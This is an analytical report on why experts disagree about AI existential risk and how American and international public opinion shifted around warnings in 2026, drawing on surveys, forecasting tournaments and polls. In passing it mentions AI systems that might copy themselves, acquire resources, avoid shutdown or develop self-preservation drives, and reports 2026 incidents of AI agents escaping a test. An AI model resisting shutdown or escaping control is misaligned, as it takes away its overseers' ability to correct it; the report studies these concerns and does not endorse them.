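Most researchers who receive a survey ignore it, and in 2023 15% replied. If those who reply hold different views from the rest, the result suffers from response bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the published median risk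 estimate is too high.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure, but weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and did not take part. The survey could also be biased in the other direction, since people excited about AI's potential may be more likely to answer.

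O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures fit the data, because the higher one counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one counts only the 4,260 people, out of 99,516 invited, whose answers O'Donovan's team used.

Self-selection can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk about AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same extinction question, ten times the researchers' median. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Only 38% of the researchers in 2023 gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI describes its respondents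 as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the narrower question, compared with 5% for the broader one. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

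A much larger effect appeared in an earlier study of college graduates. Some first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, because someone who means 0.0001% would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%.

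A single percentage for AI risk cannot distinguish chance from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. Someone asked how confident to be of rolling a star could reasonably say 1 in 6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might say 4 in 6. Some of the gap between a sceptic's estimate and a worried scientist's may arise because the sceptic counts only the dangers that somebody has demonstrated, while the scientist counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

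### Tools or agents

Severin Field asked 111 AI academics, engineers and safety researchers to rate nine statements, to find out which beliefs go together (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving one, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

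The clusters describe tendencies, and many people fit neither. In the sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A researcher can think public alarm is excessive and still think somebody should work on the problem.

Field also tested whether the experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those less familiar with it were more likely to think that people overstate the risk. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

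His data only modestly support this. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but far fewer knew the term for this idea, so some had reached it without reading the literature. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

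In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: a passage by Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI misuse. None of the texts had a clear effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have changed some minds. However, the readings were short and only 87 people finished that part of the study, so the experiment could have missed a small change.

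### Eight weeks of argument

FRI ran a longer test in April and May 2023, bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI risk as a priority) and by staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement.

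For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

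| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The groups remained far apart, and debate does not fully explain the fall in the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement either.

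The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. But they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at very different times, in about 2045 for the concerned group and about 2450 for the sceptics.

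The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for other species. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

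One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so one more test result probably won't unite the experts.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who worked with their opponents in a similar way in other disputes said that somebody had changed their beliefs. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that AI experts are unusually stubborn. The 22 participants also do not represent the profession, because FRI chose them for their disagreement. Most of the sceptics were generalists, so the project compares two kinds of forecaster as much as two opinions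 about AI.

The result matches that of a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

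Experts who disagree about the probability can also still agree about policy. One sceptic in the 2023 debate thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Communities of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He developed the idea partly by studying the marine scientists who helped Mediterranean governments agree to reduce pollution. Governments turn to such networks when they face a technical problem and don't know what they want. A network has more influence if its members hold posts in government, and less if a rival network tells officials something different.

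Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors applied the concept to AI in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argued that people from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority) and the study of existential risk had merged into one AI safety community. A newcomer might discover the subject on an online forum such as LessWrong, get advice from a careers service, win a fellowship or an essay prize, and publish preprints without waiting for peer review. Philanthropists who share the community's concerns pay for much of this. Ahmed and her co-authors argued that the community's moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other, and that its members now bring both into companies, universities and government.

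Other fields recruit in similar ways, and nearly all AI researchers publish preprints. The criticism is strongest where the same network pays for research, carries it out and judges it. Some of the evidence about expert opinion was produced this way. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 debate, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. It has also funded AI Impacts. Field held a fellowship from ERA, an AI safety research programme, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the same programme.

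None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and AI Impacts published findings that suit its critics, such as that a large minority wanted faster progress. But funding can affect which questions researchers ask. Researchers who ask for a probability of extinction will always get one. If they ask for people's single biggest worry instead, extinction will look minor if most people rank it second or third. O'Donovan and colleagues, who preferred to ask about the biggest worry, work in a department that studies science and society, and in the same paper they criticised the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks.

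### Who counts as an expert

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for efforts to settle who and what counts as scientific. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed science's usefulness when he competed with the clergy for authority, but its pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he wanted to set scientists apart from engineers.

Both camps in the AI debate dispute who counts as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. By choosing the venues, AI Impacts had decided whose opinions counted. Field argues that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, a standard that would exclude most AI researchers. Many researchers also regard worried outsiders as uninformed. In the 2023 survey,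 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Each of these definitions of expertise favours the side that proposes it, but some are easier to defend than others. A machine-learning engineer knows best why a model goes wrong, and a sociologist may know better how quickly hospitals will adopt it. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so an official who wants advice on that question needs several kinds of expert and has no good reason to let one kind decide that the others don't count.

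### An argument about intellectual roots

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more radical criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share the hope of using technology to transform humanity and create a vast, flourishing future. They trace this hope to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

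Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideas motivate both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do almost any mental task) and the people who warn that it could kill everyone. They also argue that a company can test a system with a defined job, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to build systems with specific purposes instead.

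The bioethicist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied that the acronym lumps together people with opposing politics and makes a loose set of ideas look like a conspiracy. The writer Ozy Brennan similarly objected that the seven movements disagree about a great deal. It is also a mistake to judge a claim by its origins. The correlation coefficient is still useful even though Karl Pearson and other early statisticians who developed it were committed eugenicists.

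The history helps explain why particular philanthropists and company founders took an interest in AGI so early, but it explains much less about the wider profession. Researchers who had barely thought about superhuman machines still gave a median estimate of 5%, and few of them can have got that estimate from extropianism. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, and many people who fear superintelligence would accept the argument.

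### The sceptics' institutions

The same questions about jobs, training and money apply to people who dismiss the danger. LeCun spent years at Meta, which released open-weight models and had reason to oppose restrictions on them. His new company is developing an alternative to language models, so it benefits if investors believe that language models will soon reach their limits. Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen invest in AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor work at a university, but they built their reputation on exposing exaggerated claims about AI in their book *AI Snake Oil*. Researchers who study AI's present harms have their own conferences and funders. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped fund Gebru's institute.

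Experts' financial interests are a poor guide to their views on AI risk. Many of the insiders who signed warnings in 2026 had money at stake in AI companies. Field's survey asked respondents how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, so working for a company made little difference. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, but there were at most about ten of them.

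Training may matter more. Engineers learn to fix the faults they can observe, superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened before, and philosophers are used to following an argument even to an extreme conclusion. Each habit makes a different view of the risk seem natural. But differences in training cannot explain the best-known disagreement, between LeCun on one side and Hinton and Bengio on the other, because all three helped to develop the same methods.

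### Three explanations

If experts disagreed because they had seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their views closer, and experts with access to the same information should hold similar views. Field's correlation and Samuel Marks's remark that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority slightly support this explanation. The debates count heavily against it, since people who spent dozens of hours exchanging evidence hardly changed their views. The explanation could become more important as AI systems do more things that anyone can observe.

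Different prior assumptions would explain why people who understand each other perfectly can still disagree. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, a person multiplies their starting odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI system does something that is three times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. A person who began at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to 50%. A person who began at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, moves to 0.3%. The same evidence has left them further apart in percentage points. To reach even 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if the danger is real.

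*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a related result, proved by the mathematician Robert Aumann, that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they share the same prior assumptions, openly know each other's conclusions and trust each other's rationality. When people do go on disagreeing, at least one of these conditions must have failed. In the 2023 debate, the two groups seem to have started from different assumptions, because they also disagreed about matters unrelated to AI, such as how fast the world normally changes.

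Social selection means that people join groups that already share their outlook, and then hear mostly from each other. If it explains the disagreement, an expert's views should depend on who recruited them, and opinions should change in clusters. The Harvard audience and the Epoch AI respondents show how strongly a network can concentrate one view. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects sensible trust in well-informed colleagues, although it could also be conformity. Selection cannot fully explain the disagreement, because some researchers outside these networks also put the risk at 5%.

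This evidence best fits the view that experts disagree because they start from different assumptions, and that they tend to join institutions with people who share those assumptions, which makes the differences look larger and harder to bridge. Nobody has yet measured how far those institutions also change their members' minds. A fellowship programme could measure this by surveying applicants before selection and again two years later, then comparing those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If the two groups were still similarly worried after two years, the programme would have attracted worried people without making them more worried.

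The events of 2026 are another test, because sceptics in the debate had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Since the Hugging Face incident, Narayanan has qualified his claim that people will stay in control, while LeCun has so far not changed his mind.

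## What does the public think about AI, and did it move after prominent warnings?

The warnings of July to September 2026 reached the public as well as experts. Before July, most Americans already wanted AI companies to be careful, and most still did in the autumn, so opinion moved less than many headlines suggested. The clearest change was that the share of Americans who named AI among their top priorities for the president and Congress nearly doubled between August and October.

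### What Americans thought in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned. The wording makes it easy to express concern, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. AI researchers answered similarly in 2024, when more of them named malicious use than existential risk as their biggest worry.

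In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because the question included a trade-off, this result is more informative than the finding that 91% thought some kind of guardrails were important. Respondents also put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

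These questions left out China, the main argument for going faster, but a Fox News poll in December 2025 mentioned it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A large majority therefore already favoured caution months before the warnings of 2026.

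The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

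Americans had mixed views of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but were optimistic about scientific advances. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation. So did 57% of people who said they love the technology, so support for regulation doesn't reliably indicate dislike of AI.

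Some headlines exaggerated how frightened people were. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

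### Does the public want a pause?

Campaigners could cite both Quinnipiac and AP-NORC as evidence that Americans want a pause, but the two polls asked about different things.

| | Quinnipiac University | AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | What AI companies in the US should do | How fast AI is developing |
| Options | Four, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | Too fast, about right, too slow |
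| Answers | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% something else or no opinion | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| What the answers support | Most people want companies to slow down or stop, but fewer than a third chose stopping | Most people are uneasy about the pace |
| What they leave open | Whether people who chose slowing down would also accept a pause | Whether people want anyone to act, and how |

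AP-NORC's finding that 64% think AI is developing too fast is weak evidence of support for any particular policy, because those people might want a pause, a licensing law or better schools, or might think that nothing can be done. Quinnipiac's question is much closer to the policy debate, and 77% chose one of its two restrictive options. Campaigners can fairly say that most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but it would be misleading to say that most want them to stop.

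Support for a pause could also be higher than 30%, because respondents had to choose the one option closest to their view. It would be about 54% if half of those who chose slowing down would also accept a pause, and about 35% if only a tenth would. A pollster could measure this support by asking people whether they support or oppose a pause of a stated length, with no other options.

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, shows how much the alternatives matter. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between pairs of policies:

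| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

Support for a ban was thus 21% or 63%, depending on what else voters could choose. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the data centre would be built under no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it would have mandatory safeguards.

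The institute campaigns for standards like these, and its question described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option without regulation put all the responsibility on users. Few people would choose the second option, so the 70-point lead for standards is a poor guide to what would happen in a real campaign, where opponents would describe the costs. The direction of the result is more reliable. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight wordings, and Quinnipiac and CBS, which do not campaign on AI, also found that people prefer restraint to a complete stop.

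### How important is AI to voters?

Navigator Research regularly asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when AI was level with crime and taxes. AI gained more than any other issue Navigator tested that year.

AI still trailed well behind the cost of living, which 61% chose, the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Because respondents chose five issues, a secondary concern could easily make the list, and someone who would rank AI fifth counts as much as someone who would rank it first.

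Most people also seem to think about AI's dangers mainly when asked. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 Americans from February to April 2025 for its Pulse project. A majority said they worried about AI's impact on their lives and society "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%), although on average respondents agreed that AI poses significant danger.

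More Americans have seen other threats as likely causes of human extinction than AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for a world war.

The Pulse survey is also relevant to the argument that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Respondents rated several statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3. A statement about algorithmic bias and privacy averaged 1.4, one about severe danger from AI averaged 1.2, and one in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3. People who agreed more with the first statement also tended to agree more with the second, so the public does not seem to divide into the camps that scientists do. Warnings could still distract people, because someone can care about both problems and hear about only one of them in the news.

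### Parties and generations

Republicans and Democrats largely agree on basic safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed Americans in February and March 2026, also found little partisan division on AI compared with immigration, inflation and the economy.

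The parties differ more over how alarmed to be. Just after the September warnings, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap has probably grown. In 2023, when the first letters appeared, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov repeated the question in September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

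This pattern is consistent with people taking cues from political leaders, since President Trump promotes AI and has opposed slowing it down. It also suggests that scientists' warnings may have affected Democrats more. But the comparison cannot show which of these happened, because the two measurements were taken three years apart and people call themselves "liberal" or "conservative" based partly on their opinions.

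How concern about AI varies with age depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share who were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. Young people may object to how quickly AI is changing their job prospects while still finding it exciting. That would explain both results, although the polls also sampled different groups, with AP-NORC interviewing all adults and the AI Policy Institute only likely voters.

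### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually wary of AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

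The Chinese figure may not represent the whole population, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than average. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The figure still suggests that the Chinese government would face less public resistance to speeding up AI than the American government would. But even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that the Chinese public would oppose a treaty to slow AI, because people can expect AI products to be useful and still fear a loss of control.

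YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, the same week that Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development. If worry was growing in both Britain and the United States, purely American causes such as the midterm campaign cannot fully explain it. But Britons also read about AI and jobs, so growing worry in both countries wouldn't show that the warnings caused it.

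### Did the letters of 2023 change opinion?

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date of the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Later surveys used the same wording.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
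| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The second figure comes from YouGov (2023), and the third from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. With random samples of these sizes, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of more than about 2 points between the first two polls, or about 4 points between the second and the third. The first fall is close to what chance could explain, but the second is much larger than that.

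The series starts after the letter, so it cannot show whether the letter raised concern. It does show that any jump in concern in the spring of 2023 did not last. The extinction statement followed that May, yet concern was no higher six months later.

Other questions give a more mixed picture. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Rethink Priorities, however, found that general worry rose modestly over the same two years. A randomly chosen respondent from 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, and a 57% chance of being more worried than one from June 2023, where 50% would mean no change.

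Those two numbers also provide a rough test of whether the extinction statement, which appeared between the April and June surveys, raised worry. If worry had jumped after the statement, June respondents would have been much closer to the 2025 level than April respondents. They were only slightly closer, and the difference could easily be chance.

These results are compatible. People may have become less afraid of extinction while growing more worried about AI in general, or they may have found more uses for AI without becoming comfortable with it. None of the results suggests that the 2023 letters caused a large and lasting rise in public fear. The letters may still have influenced politicians, who can act without a change in public opinion.

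### Did opinion change between July and September 2026?

Quinnipiac offers one of the best comparisons for 2026 because it asked the same question about AI's effect on daily life before and after the summer. The earlier figures are from its trend report, Quinnipiac University (2026).

| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
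| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion became much more negative in the year before the warnings and changed little afterward. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March, according to Texas Scorecard (2026), and the two-point fall since then is smaller than the sampling error for that poll. But the question was about daily life, and someone who reads that AI agents escaped from a test may become more afraid for humanity without expecting more harm from the assistant on their phone.

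Questions about how fast AI is advancing are closer to what Amodei and the staff letter warned about, and several pollsters asked them during the year. The first row of the table below comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
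|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

In two YouGov polls taken three weeks apart in May, the share of all respondents who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71% to 65%, but the share among those who gave an opinion rose from 71% to 74%. The results differ because nobody was undecided in the first poll, while 12% gave no opinion in the second. Differences in how pollsters treat undecided people can therefore create or hide a change of several points.

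For the same reason, AP-NORC's low figure in the last column does not prove that the September warnings backfired. AP-NORC found far more people who thought AI was moving too slowly than YouGov or Pew did, which probably reflects its methods. These polls can show only that there was no large rise. A rise of 15 points would probably have been visible despite the differences between pollsters, but a rise of 4 points would not.

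The total may also have stayed stable because Democrats became more worried as Republicans became less so. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In late July the figures were 68% and 56%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives AP-NORC's September figures as 76% and 54%. Each party's sample is fairly small and the last pair comes from a different pollster, so these opposite shifts are only a possibility, but they fit YouGov's results on extinction.

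Fear of extinction itself probably did rise. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 and YouGov's 46% in 2023 come from questions too different to compare. Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, which is a weaker claim than YouGov's wording about AI ending the human race. On YouGov's wording, even liberals reached only 61% in September 2026.

A March 2026 YouGov poll gives a better clue. It found that 41% of people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. Since AI is a technology, concern about AI alone should logically have been no higher. By September, concern about AI was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Part of this apparent rise could come from the wording, however. AI researchers gave a higher estimate for extinction when a question specified a cause, and mentioning AI may have had the same effect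 on the public.

Support for regulation also grew. Navigator found 66% support in October, up six points from December 2025. The increase is probably real, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people. But it could have happened at any time in those ten months.

The timing of the warnings fits changes in AI's salience better than changes in the other measures. On Navigator's list of priorities, AI gained 4 points in the eight months from December to August, and then 10 points in the next two months. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay followed in September. AI also rose more than the other issues on the list, which makes a general change in how people answered less likely. The warnings may therefore have made many people who already thought AI was dangerous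 consider it urgent, while persuading few others of the danger.

### Jobs, electricity bills and children

Even the rise in salience had several possible causes. The incidents made news, and the warnings would have got less attention without them. Candidates for Congress were also campaigning on AI and data centres before the November elections, which could have made the issue more important to the public even without the scientists' warnings.

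Worry about jobs is a strong alternative to scientists' warnings as an explanation for the earlier change in opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while more people also came to expect harm from AI. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in a year, to 75%. Over the same year, the share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points to 47%, the largest increase in any age group.

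*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of the 21% who named job losses. Texas Scorecard reported that 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and electricity costs were the most common reason. People who object to a local data centre may sign the same petition as people who fear superintelligence, and pollsters cannot distinguish the two groups if they only ask about support for restrictions.

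Public concern about children's use of AI is harder to measure. In March 2026, 79% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about the effect of technology on children's development, nearly twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race. The question covered phones and social media as well as chatbots, so the result doesn't show how much AI has added to that concern.

Navigator asked people in October to choose their two greatest concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44%, while the economy and effects on society each got 35%. But the safety option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so people worried about scams would have chosen the same answer as people who share Geoffrey Hinton's concern about a threat to humanity.

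Navigator's next polls could help separate the campaign's effect from other causes. If AI falls back towards 11% after the midterm advertising ends, the election probably explains much of the rise. If it stays near 21% while AI news is quiet, the warnings and incidents of 2026 will have had a more lasting effect than the letters of 2023 seem to have had.

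## Do alarming or hopeful messages change people's minds?

Survey experiments can separate a warning's effect from that of other news, which polls taken before and after the warning cannot do. Academics and campaigners have tested more than a dozen kinds of message about AI. A few minutes of reading can change what people say about AI's dangers, though often only slightly. Opinions about regulation change less than beliefs about AI, and very little evidence exists on whether either change lasts.

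### Headlines about extinction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the largest test. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

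Reading five headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average answer was 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and could have been due to chance.

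Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether the same headlines made people less worried about immediate harms. The results were mixed:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about catastrophe | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
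| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

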